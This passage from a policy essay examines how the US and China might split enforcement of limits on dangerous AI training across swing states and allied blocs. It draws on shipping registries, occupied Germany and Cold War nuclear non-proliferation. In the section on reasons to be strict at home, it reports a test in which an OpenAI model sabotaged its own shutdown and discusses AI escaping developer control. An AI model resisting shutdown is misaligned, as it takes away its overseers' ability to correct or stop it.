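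Kazakhstan has faced no visible penalty for staying in both blocs. On 2 October two Kazakh telecoms companies and Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO had reached 38 members by mid-August. Most of that growth came before the letter leaked, so it is not evidence of defiance. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most of Pax Silica's other members, so its absence could easily mean nothing.

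In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble*, an article in China's Global Times, Qi and Yin (2026) quoted observers who condemned the demand as coercion. Yet exclusive membership would make divided enforcement easier, because everyone would know which bloc each state was in. But if Washington expelled Kazakhstan for refusing to choose, and treated it as China's responsibility, Beijing would have to police a site that may soon hold 100,000 American chips. Washington would probably stop the chips first, and Kazakhstan would then have a strong reason to replace them with Huawei's.

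### How two bidders lower the standard

A state that can still choose between the blocs can promise its minerals, military bases or market to whichever power gives it more chips. It can also ask for lighter oversight as part of the deal.

Suppose each power values having a certain state in its sphere at 10. The state will join whichever power inspects it less, and if the offers are equal, it is equally likely to join either. Each step down in strictness adds an expected loss of 2 for each power, because a catastrophe would hurt both regardless of which was in charge.

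If both offer full inspections, each can expect 5. If Washington then lowers its offer by one step, it wins the state for certain and gets 8, while Beijing gets −2. Beijing can match the offer and expect 3, or go a step lower and get 6. The same reasoning holds at every level, so the two powers keep undercutting each other until no inspections are left. With five steps, both end up with −5, 10 less than they expected at the start, and neither is any more likely to win the state.

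Undercutting stops being worthwhile only if a power loses more than 5 from a single step. A clever government would therefore ask for small concessions, such as two weeks' notice before an inspection or an exemption for university clusters. Each would seem harmless compared with gaining the state. The powers could trust each other completely to police their own spheres and still undercut each other, as long as each wants the state more than it fears one more exemption.

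The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum standard of oversight for every swing state and competing in other ways, as China already does to some extent. Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and a weather-forecasting system for 30 countries, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026). Offering money or training adds little to the danger, but supplying chips is riskier because every shipment adds hardware that someone must monitor.

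The best evidence about such bargains comes from the UAE, and not all of it suggests weaker oversight. In 2023 and 2024 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to reassure Washington. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. In February 2026 G42 offered a system that would let others continuously verify where its advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). G42 proposed the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries.

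A swing state may accept closer monitoring if the power it is courting cares about it. Washington mainly wanted to keep the chips away from China and got a good deal of help with that, but it has not asked the UAE to limit what Emirati companies train. A bidding contest would do the most damage to rules that neither power puts first, which could include limits on dangerous training.

Current politics can also affect the terms on which a state gets chips. The United States eased its AI chip curbs for the UAE after the Emirates supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline displayed beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. In March 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, had praised the UAE's courage during that conflict, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's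 AI footprint* (2026) reports. If the United States gives chips as a reward for help in a war, it will find it harder to withhold them over a worrying training run.

### An earlier attempt to sort the world

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set terms for every country's access to advanced chips. Its AI Diffusion Framework, which exempted published model weights from control, also divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. Every other country had a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s up to 2027. Buyers that met strict security conditions could get more, and a government that reached an agreement with the United States could double its limit.

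Small orders did not count towards the limit, so a company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of it. That many chips could reach Scher and colleagues' ban threshold in two weeks of training. The administration was trying to control where large amounts of computing power ended up, not to stop every dangerous training run.

The middle tier included India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. Less than two years later, they were five of the nine countries that joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. A map of spheres could go out of date just as fast. Kazakhstan was also in the middle tier, and its planned 100,000 chips would be twice the national limit even if none were faster than an H100.

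Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned that the limits would push middle-tier countries to look elsewhere for AI, which in practice meant China. Other critics predicted that these countries would combine open models with whatever chips they could get and avoid depending on either power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, just before companies had to start complying. Officials objected that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. In the same week, Washington and Abu Dhabi announced plans for an enormous AI campus in the UAE.

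Because the framework never took full effect, no one can say whether the critics were right. Kazakhstan's behaviour since then looks a little like a third way, except that the country has made itself dependent on both powers rather than on neither. The Emirati deal is better evidence, because a wealthy middle-tier state quickly got much better terms once the fixed limits were gone. A US–Chinese agreement would face the same pressure from every state that thought it had been put in the wrong sphere.

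### Four ways to place a swing state

The two powers could assign each swing state to one of them. This would be quick, and officials would know whom to call when a training run began. But the responsible power would still need the host country's police, as the Busan case showed, and a government that learned of its assignment from a communiqué might refuse to send them. The powers would probably also haggle over the list. Neither would want the other to have the Gulf, for example, and they could easily spend years negotiating while the data centres were built.

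Alternatively, each state could choose its own enforcer. A government that had agreed to its enforcer would be more likely to cooperate, but letting states choose is what produces the bidding. Britain and France allowed something similar in the New Hebrides, where settlers from other countries had to choose between British and French law. To limit shopping around, both powers would have to apply the same rules in every swing state and refuse side deals that weakened those rules. A choice could also bind the state for, say, five years, so that it could not threaten to switch sides during an investigation.

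Sharing responsibility would let both powers act in the same swing state. If one was lenient toward a project, the other could intervene. But they would either return to joint enforcement there and quarrel over evidence and command, or work separately and interfere with each other, as they might in Johor. Swing states might like having two patrons to appeal to, which is itself a reason to doubt the arrangement.

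The last possibility is for a neutral inspectorate, with staff from countries that both powers accept, to visit data centres only in swing states. Coe and Vaynman's security problem would be milder than with inspections inside the US or China, because neither power would have to open its own laboratories. A system like G42's could help if it reported to the inspectorate as well as to Washington. But a neutral inspectorate can still be used for spying, as American intelligence used the United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. Beijing would remember that when reviewing the choice of inspectors.

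An inspectorate would also need someone to act on its findings. It could report a forbidden training run within hours, but the host government would have to cut the power, and if that government refused, the United States or China would have to pressure it.

A combination seems best. Most states have no data centre large enough to matter much, so they could choose an enforcer under common rules without causing much concern. The inspectorate would be worth setting up for the few that have one, such as the UAE, Malaysia and soon perhaps Kazakhstan, because both powers have the strongest reasons to make concessions there. The scheme would work only if Washington and Beijing agreed on the common rules before they began recruiting.

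### Objections from the policed

Under all of these schemes, the United States and China would set limits for countries that had no say in them. Smaller states faced a similar prospect in 1942, when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed that four powers, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, should keep the peace after the war while other countries disarmed. Each of these "Four Policemen" would take the lead in its own part of the world, which makes the plan one of the closest precedents for divided enforcement.

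Stalin raised one of the first objections, although the Soviet Union was to be one of the four policemen. When Roosevelt described the idea at Tehran in 1943, Stalin replied that small European countries would resent giving China power over them. The smaller states made their own case in 1945, at the San Francisco conference that wrote the United Nations Charter. By then France had joined the four, and each of the five was to have a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, led an attempt to narrow the veto. Ten delegations voted for it, twenty voted against and fifteen abstained. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that they could go home and say they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy to make the point.

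The smaller states signed the UN Charter, and they won broader powers for the General Assembly to debate any issue. Their main complaint was that the great powers could judge everyone else's conduct and block any judgement of their own conduct. The same complaint would apply if AI enforcement were divided, because the United States could order the closure of a laboratory in an allied country, but only the United States would police laboratories in California.

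India has made a similar objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968. It has never signed because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. India later built its own nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that depended on India's cooperation would have to offer it better terms than the treaty did.

Pakistan, an elected member of the Security Council, warned the Council in 2026 about the denial of technology. The worry is reasonable. A country could want a few thousand chips for its hospitals and universities, and an agreement against dangerous training would give both powers a respectable reason to refuse. They could also use the agreement to protect their own companies from competitors, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that motive.

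Neither power has yet prepared its partners for such an arrangement. In a paper for a United Nations meeting in July 2026, China declared that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology, as Stanciuc reports. Beijing would have trouble reconciling that with an order to close a Pakistani data centre. Helberg, by contrast, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Simanjuntak. He wants countries to rely on partnership with the United States instead, but governments that lost access to American models overnight in June would be hard to persuade.

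Still, there is a serious argument for policing states that have not consented. Laos, for example, has no say in whether a company in Shenzhen or San Francisco trains a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, though the pandemic would kill people in Laos too. An agreement between the US and China would not give Laos a say, but it would reduce the risk Laos faces. People in small countries may also need the protection more, because their governments have fewer means of defending themselves and could do very little about a dangerous project abroad.

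That argument justifies stopping a run that could kill people in many countries, but not keeping ordinary chips from Pakistan. If the two powers relied on it, they would owe other states some evidence that a project was dangerous, and compensation if the evidence was wrong. They could also guarantee access to safe models and to chips for civilian use, which would address much of Pakistan's worry.

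South-East Asian states might get such promises more easily by negotiating together, which would also make it harder for the two powers to win them over one by one. Simanjuntak suggests they could ask for guaranteed notice before Washington restricts its partners' access to advanced models, though she thinks the region is probably too divided to bargain as a bloc.

The argument from protection depends mainly on what the two powers do at home. They have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the systems that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues listed, so much of the danger to Laos comes from the countries that would offer to protect it. If Washington or Beijing shut down a run in Kazakhstan while letting one of its own companies continue a larger one, Laos would be hardly any safer, and Kazakhstan would have a good case for refusing next time.

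## Why a power might police its own bloc lightly

A government could sign an agreement in good faith, share its rival's fear of a catastrophe, and still shut down fewer projects than it promised. Lenient enforcement, which means policing one's own sphere less strictly than the agreement requires, can happen without any plan to cheat. A government might hire too few inspectors, or a minister might delay a raid until after an election. The other power would see only that a training run had gone on longer than it should have.

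### Cost, advantage and strain

The power that polices a bloc also pays for the policing. Washington would have to hire the inspectors, fight the court cases and give up whatever any company it closed would have earned. The lower risk of a catastrophe would benefit China and everyone else as much as the US, so each government has a reason to do less than would be best for both.

A government might also want a forbidden project to succeed. If a company in an allied country trained a model above the limit and it proved very capable and apparently safe, American companies and intelligence agencies might get to use it before anyone in China had one as good. Beijing would face the same temptation with a laboratory in Hangzhou or Karachi. Having more inspectors would not help, because a government that wanted the project to succeed would not send them.

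Strict policing also strains relations with allies and with industry at home. In the Busan case, Washington would have had to threaten a Korean chip maker to stop a Korean developer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies resist rules by pointing to China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. A president who ordered an American company to abandon a training run could expect some of that money to go to opponents. Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but many Chinese cities have put public money into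 AI companies and data centres, and their officials would be reluctant to close them.

### How much effort a power would choose

A small model shows how these motives add up. Suppose there is one dangerous project in a power's sphere. The power chooses an effort e, from 0 (ignoring the project) to 1 (doing everything it can). Effort costs c·e²/2, so each further step costs more than the last, as it would if inspectors began with the largest data centres and ended by searching warehouses. The project escapes with probability q(1 − e), and if it does, each power loses H. A power that thinks only of itself will want to minimise

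c·e²/2 + q(1 − e)H

and it does so by choosing e = qH/c. If the two governments minimised their combined losses, they would count H twice and choose 2qH/c.

With q = 0.2, H = 30 and c = 15, the power acting for itself chooses an effort of 0.4, while the two powers together would want 0.8. The project's chance of escaping is 12% at an effort of 0.4 and 4% at 0.8.

Suppose that each power has one such project to police. If both choose 0.4, each can expect to lose 8.4, including what it spends on policing. If both choose 0.8, each loses 7.2. But if one power drops to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.8, the first loses only 6.0 and the other loses 9.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The trust threshold calculation assumed that each power would rather keep the agreement as long as the other did, but here that holds only if the other side can notice a drop in effort and respond. Once it responds in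 kind, both are 1.2 worse off than if they had kept to 0.8.

If a power seeks an advantage, leniency brings it a private gain of b(1 − e). With b = 3, its effort falls to (qH − b)/c, or 0.2, and the chance of escape rises to 16%. If the gain is an equal loss to the rival, the two cancel out, and the best joint effort is still 0.8. Trouble with allies and industry is better modelled as a higher cost of policing, c. Doubling c also lowers effort to 0.2, but it lowers the best joint effort to 0.4.

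| Case | Effort the power chooses | Best effort for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Advantage over the rival worth 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Policing twice as costly | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Harm mostly abroad (5 at home, 30 to the rival) | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Catastrophe costs each power 75 | 1 | 1 |

Even if a rival could measure a government's enforcement effort at 0.2, it could not tell from that number alone whether the government was seeking an advantage or struggling with its own industry. The difference would matter a lot, because money or technical help might solve a government's trouble with its industry but would not stop it from seeking an advantage.

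The last row of the table is the most hopeful. When H reaches 75, a power makes a full effort for its own sake, and its rival has nothing more to ask of it. With the private gain of 3, this happens when H reaches 90. So if an escaped project could destroy a country, leniency ought to disappear.

That conclusion has two weak points. First, H is the harm that officials expect. If a catastrophe would do 75 units of harm but officials see only a one-in-ten chance that the warnings are right, they will act as if H were 7.5 and choose an effort of 0.1. Second, the gain b may grow along with the danger, since a more capable system is worth more to whoever has it. If b is more than a fifth of H (q is one fifth here), the power makes no effort, however large H becomes.

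The model also treats each government as one person with one project, and it leaves out the rest of the world. If other countries together stood to lose another 30, a full effort would be best for everyone, and even the 0.8 that the two powers might agree on would be too low. All the figures are invented, so only the direction of the effects is meaningful.

### Ships that choose their own regulator

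States have policed their own merchant ships under common rules for generations. Under the law of the sea, a ship answers mainly to the state whose flag it flies. That state is supposed to survey the ship, certify it and investigate its accidents. Many owners register their ships abroad, and the countries that welcome them run what the industry calls open registries and critics call flags of convenience.

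The registry collects the fees, but when a ship is wrecked, the damage usually happens elsewhere. The tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta, broke up in 1999, and its oil came ashore in Brittany. Three years later the *Prestige*, registered in the Bahamas, polluted the coast of Galicia. Both flag states had much less to lose from a bad tanker than France or Spain did.

*Flag states and safety* (2002), a paper in *Maritime Policy & Management*, used the Lloyd's casualty database for 1997 to 1999 to compare the safety records of ships under different flags. Flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags, and also a worse one than the second or international registers that some maritime countries run alongside their main ones. But flags of convenience differed considerably from one another, and the paper concluded that the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to be inferior.

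American figures for 2006 also suggest that the large open registries were not especially bad. Panama, Liberia and Malta had the most ships detained for safety reasons in US ports, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics noted that their detention ratios were about average for the size of their registries. The International Chamber of Shipping cited the "positive performance" of open registries, according to The Maritime Executive's *ICS Defends Open Registries, Australia Not So Sure* (2016). The chamber represents shipowners, who use these flags. The International Transport Workers' Federation attributes most reported cases of abandoned crews and unpaid wages to ships under flags of convenience, the news site Context reports. But most of the world's tonnage now sails under open registries, so they would account for a large share of cases even if they were no worse than the rest. A ship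 can also be seaworthy even if its crew is unpaid.

Casualty rates have a similar problem. Old ships have more accidents, and their owners have more reason to look for an undemanding flag. Part of the gap between lax and strict registries may therefore come from the ships that lax registries attract, and only part from poor inspection, though this makes little difference to a country whose beaches are at risk.

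Ship registries show that divided enforcement need not produce uniformly bad policing. Established registries had a reputation to protect, and foreign ports could inspect and detain their ships. New registries needed customers, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Both AI blocs resemble the new registries, since they are new and have grown fast, and a power that is still recruiting partners is poorly placed to start by raiding their data centres. Developers are less mobile than shipowners, though. An owner can change a ship's flag with paperwork, but 100,000 installed chips are hard to move, so developers would mostly shop for a lenient regulator before building a data centre.

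### Germany in four zones

After the Second World War the Allies tried something close to divided enforcement. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France each occupied a zone of Germany. They had agreed to disarm the country completely and to eliminate or control any industry that could make weapons. An Allied Control Council in Berlin set common policy unanimously, and each power's commander carried it out in his zone.

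Within months of Germany's surrender, the occupying powers were accusing one another of being too lax about disarmament. According to Papers Past's *Allegation by Russians*, a press report of the time, Moscow radio declared in December 1945 that the British were maintaining "mighty German armed forces" in their zone, and the newspaper *Izvestia* put them at about 1.5 million men. Papers Past's *Armed Germans* records that the Soviet memorandum behind these claims listed an army group with its own operational staff, two corps of 100,000 men each, tanks and squadrons of fighter-bombers. The British replied that they had already disbanded two million German soldiers, but admitted to keeping half a million more for essential work or for transfer to the French and Soviet zones.

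A British correspondent explained that the army was short of men and needed the Germans for administrative work. If so, the charge was exaggerated but partly true, and the motive was to save manpower. Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet commander, proposed sending a commission to the British zone. Field Marshal Montgomery agreed, provided that it also visited the other three. He said that no zone commander had openly criticised another's administration before, and wondered how far the others would follow the precedent.

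By the following summer the Americans were the ones demanding an inspection. Their proposal covered factories as well as troops, and *Disarmament in Germany* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that the Soviet side blocked it for that reason. The foreign ministers argued about it in Paris on 9 July. In the US State Department's *United States Delegation Record, Council of Foreign Ministers, Second Session, Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (1946), Vyacheslav Molotov complained that nobody had acted on a Soviet call for an investigation in every zone. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, answered that the Soviets had wanted to inspect only troops and had refused to let the other powers' representatives into their zone. Each side was asking to inspect what the other had more of, which was soldiers for the British and weapons factories for the Soviets.

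These minutes are an American record of an American argument, but Russian historians have since confirmed the main point from Soviet documents. Sobolev and Khazanov, in *German Specialists in the USSR*, write that the Soviet authorities rebuilt several aircraft plants and design offices in their zone, which "of course" violated what the Allies had agreed at Yalta. In April 1946 all four commanders signed a law that forbade research on rocket engines, pulsejets and gas turbines. Ivan Serov, a senior secret police officer in the Soviet zone, warned Stalin that the law could cause the Soviets "additional difficulties". In June the American deputy commander, General Lucius Clay, told his Soviet counterpart that he had facts about jet production in the Soviet zone and about an aircraft plant that the French had restored and were using to make engines. A restored production line in the Soviet zone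 was also making V-2 missiles, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

Early on 22 October 1946, Soviet officers and soldiers went to the homes of the German specialists and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. With their families they numbered around 7,000, and within two weeks the authorities had spread them among 31 enterprises. The prototypes and machine tools followed. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* reports that Soviet officials had worried that the Allies would accuse them of breaking the rules and demand inspections. They also wanted secrecy and did not want to rebuild German industry for the Germans. After the move, the forbidden work continued in a place that no Allied commission could ask to visit. A power that closed an AI laboratory in a partner country and moved the staff and model home would be doing much the same.

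The Western powers also wanted German weapons expertise. The United States took more than 1,600 specialists for its own programmes, and Britain drew up a list of 1,500, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union.

The Americans and British were slower to demolish German factories than Moscow wanted. The US State Department (1947) recorded that in February 1947 the British and Soviet members of the Control Council traded accusations about who had taken over German industry. In March Molotov alleged that the Americans had failed to destroy war plants in their zone, and Marshall (1947) reported in *The Secretary of State to the President* that he had rebutted the charge. According to the US State Department's *Report by the Coordinating Committee to the Council of Foreign Ministers* (1947), the four powers agreed to eliminate one category of war plant as soon as possible. The Soviet and French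 delegations wanted a date for two more categories, but the Americans and British would not give one until the powers had settled how much industry Germany should keep. Money was probably part of the reason. Byrnes had said in Paris that the American zone would cost his government $200 million in 1946, and a Germany with fewer factories would have found it harder to pay for its own food.

By then all four governments had accepted in principle a joint commission of inquiry. One of the Soviet delegation's conditions was that the commission look for military formations. The American delegation said it knew of none. A year later the Soviet commander walked out of the Control Council, which ended four-power government of Germany.

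Most of this evidence is officials' accounts of one another's failings, and no neutral body measured how strictly each zone enforced the rules. The Soviet violation is the best established because the evidence for it comes from Soviet files. But the occupation did achieve its most important aim. The Control Council formally dissolved the German armed forces in 1946, and none of the four powers tried to revive them while governing Germany together. All four feared a new German army, but rockets and jet engines were useful to whichever power got the engineers. In the model's terms, H was large and b was small for the army, while for the research it was closer to the reverse.

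### What each side expects of the other

Many Americans who oppose an AI agreement expect China to behave as the Soviet Union did in its zone. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing favours limits on AI because it intends to cheat. They write that courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so a slowdown that only its competitors respected would help it catch up. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet record on arms control, and a Chinese habit of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations.

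The United States and China have never had a binding AI agreement, so China has not broken one. Its record in other areas is mixed. After losing a World Trade Organization case in 2014, China scrapped its export quotas on rare earths, as the ruling required, but in 2025 it announced its new licensing rule for the same minerals.

An environmental case is closer to what an AI agreement would require. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer and that every country had promised to stop making by 2010, were rising again. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government at first questioned the scale of the problem. It then inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region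 had fallen back to their earlier level. So Chinese companies broke a treaty that their government had signed, as Dodge and Hochberg would predict, but the government enforced it once foreigners had proof. They could get that proof because the gas blew across the Yellow Sea, whereas an AI training run gives off nothing as easy to detect from abroad.

The other half of the argument, that the law would bind American companies, is also open to doubt. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. Congress has passed no law limiting the training of AI models. Dodge and Hochberg themselves list ways in which American technology has reached China despite restrictions, in a section they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing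 restricted Nvidia chips. At least eleven Chinese organisations looked for restricted chips through cloud services. Customers in China kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI had nominally banned the region. Renting chips was mostly legal at the time. Unless an agreement is written into American rules, a company can follow all of those rules and still do what the agreement was meant to prevent.

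A Chinese official could just as easily suspect that Washington would shield its own companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that month said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had defended scrapping President Biden's AI order, arguing that it hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would restrain its own. In December 2025, after a long campaign by Nvidia against chip controls, President Trump said the company could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Chinese buyers gained from that decision, but it also showed them how much an American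 company could influence US security policy.

The suspicion fits less well with June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two of its best models for every customer. A government that was only protecting its industry would hardly have done that. But the order, like China's draft export controls, was about foreigners' access. Both governments seem willing to hurt their own companies to keep a capability from foreigners. Dividing enforcement would require them to stop their own leading developers from creating such a capability, which neither has yet done.

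Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they argue that lax enforcement would be easier to detect in the United States than in China. If Washington went easy on an American laboratory, a lawsuit, a leak or an angry former employee would probably expose it, and Chinese diplomats could read about it in the newspapers. Americans would have far fewer ways of learning that Beijing had done the same. American openness has limits, though, because the most sensitive tests of AI models are classified under the June executive order.

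### Reasons to be strict at home

Governments also have selfish reasons to police their own developers. An AI system that escapes its makers' control is likely to do so first in the country where they built it. In May 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether several models would let themselves be shut down. According to Dodge and Hochberg, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow it, and in 79 without that instruction. The tests were contrived and o3 is now an old model, but no government would want the first serious case to happen in its own country.

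Leaders also dislike private organisations that become powerful enough to rival the state. Dodge and Hochberg conclude from Anthropic's Mythos model that a single company can now produce offensive cyber capability on a larger scale than states can. They offer this as a reason to doubt that agreements can work, but it is at least as good a reason for a government to control such a company closely.

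Beijing has hurt national champions for lesser reasons, without anyone abroad asking it to. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from going public, two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised the regulators in a speech. In April 2021 they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion.

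If this fear is strong enough, much of the leniency problem goes away. This case is the last row of the table, where each power makes a full effort in its own interest. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation rests on a similar fear.

Enforcement therefore depends a lot on whether officials believe the danger is real. Transformer's article notes that China's main plan for AI in the economy never mentions superintelligence, and that Chinese policymakers tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. It also quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". Officials who think this way will see little reason to close a profitable laboratory. Views can change quickly, though, as they did in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos.

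Even a government that feared private AI companies as rivals would not be equally strict with everyone. A laboratory in Busan or Karachi does not threaten the authority of the White House or the Communist Party, so this fear would do little to make either power police its partners. A government could also take over a company that worried it, which would remove the rival but keep the project. The other power would then face the same dangerous training run, now guarded by soldiers.

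Self-interest should therefore work best on private laboratories at home. These account for a large part of the danger, because most of the computing power is in the two countries and companies own most of it. Self-interest would work worst on projects that the two governments run themselves or have quietly asked a company to run, because a ministry training a forbidden model would have to order its own project to close.

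## How the Cold War superpowers restrained their own nuclear allies

From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each pressed its own allies not to build nuclear weapons and mostly left its rival's allies to its rival. That is much of what divided AI enforcement would require. The nuclear case is the closest precedent for rivals policing their own blocs, and it includes both hard-won successes and some large favours to allies.

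Before turning to restraint, both superpowers gave up secrecy in the 1950s and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China, as the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes. Soon afterwards they worked together to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. In 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature.

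### How much the superpowers agreed

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons, and it bars those that have them from giving them to anyone or helping others make them. American and Soviet diplomats negotiated the core of the text between themselves and presented identical drafts in 1967. But no article obliges the United States to stop South Korea from building nuclear weapons, or the Soviet Union to stop Romania.

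West Germany was the ally over which the two superpowers came closest to making a deal. Washington had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed NATO crews, and Moscow feared that this would bring German officers too close to controlling nuclear weapons. The Americans dropped the fleet, and the Soviets tolerated American bombs in Europe as long as Americans controlled them.

In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman called the superpowers' joint restraint of their allies collusion. Their theory combines two older ones. The first is that most states comply willingly, because they would rather live without the bomb if their neighbours do too. The second is that a few states want it anyway and have to be coerced. Coercion takes money and loses goodwill, so the superpowers could sustain it only against a small number of states. Neither wanted to do it alone, because the other could then avoid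 the expense and win over the offended ally. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers came to favour collusion in the 1960s, after France and China had become nuclear powers and much more difficult allies.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti was not convinced. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argued that the Soviet Union had worried about Germany all along, and that American policy changed because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. Washington therefore wanted as few governments as possible, even allied ones, to be able to launch nuclear weapons.

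Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, puts more weight on American self-interest. He argues that the United States has worked since the start of the nuclear age to slow, halt or reverse the spread of the bomb among both friends and enemies, using treaties, alliances, sanctions and even preventive military action. It did so to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action. A government with those motives would restrain its allies whether or not a rival did the same.

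Both accounts seem partly right. West Germany looks like collusion, because Moscow cared a great deal and Washington gave something up. South Korea and Taiwan fit Gavin's account better, since the Soviet Union had little to do with either. The superpowers negotiated a common rule, and each then enforced it on its allies largely for its own reasons. This is encouraging for dividing AI enforcement, because the two powers might not need a detailed pact about every ally, though each would need to object to what its own allies were building.

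### Three American allies

Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that scholars think the United States coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programmes.

In 1954 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, which left open the possibility of making them elsewhere. A few years later his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, agreed with France and Italy to develop them together, but Charles de Gaulle came to power in 1958 and ended the scheme. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that German leaders still wanted a bomb because they doubted that Americans would risk their own cities for Germany, and that they gave up because Washington threatened to withdraw its military protection if they didn't. He argues that such a threat works only if the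 ally badly needs the protection and believes it can keep that protection by complying.

West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Gerzhoy makes a strong case about what German leaders wanted, but Willy Brandt, the chancellor who signed, also wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc and may have needed less coercion than his predecessors. Washington was also closing off the option of building nuclear weapons, and West Germany had no bomb factory to find.

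In 1971 the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea, and President Park Chung-hee, unsure how long the rest would stay, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials examined nuclear purchases more closely, and by early 1975 they had concluded that Park wanted a bomb. The main evidence was his plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Washington held up financing for a power reactor and warned that the whole relationship, including the alliance, was at stake. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also put pressure on Seoul. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

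Some of the research continued. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched some uranium in 2000.

The United States twice pressured Taiwan to stop work that could have led to nuclear weapons. Taiwan had bought a Canadian research reactor of much the same type as the one India used to make its plutonium, and in 1976 American officials suspected it of secret reprocessing. They threatened to end civilian nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan agreed to stop. In the 1980s its scientists started again. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA, and in January 1988 he left for the United States. Washington then had the evidence to insist that Taiwan shut the reactor down, and Taiwan did so within months. It could hardly refuse, because nuclear power stations running on American-supplied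 fuel produced about half of its electricity.

The United States had great leverage over Taiwan, but it still took twelve years and a spy inside Taiwan's nuclear research institute to end the island's nuclear weapons program. Taiwan's 1976 promise had some value, but the United States still had to monitor whether its dependent ally was keeping it.

### Moscow's allies

The Soviet Union relied less on threats because it set up its nuclear exports to keep allies from getting material for a bomb. It supplied Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary with power reactors and fuel, then took back the used fuel, which contained plutonium formed in the reactor. Moscow also kept enrichment and large-scale reprocessing at home. An East European government that wanted a weapon would have had to steal fuel that the Soviets counted, with Soviet troops stationed nearby.

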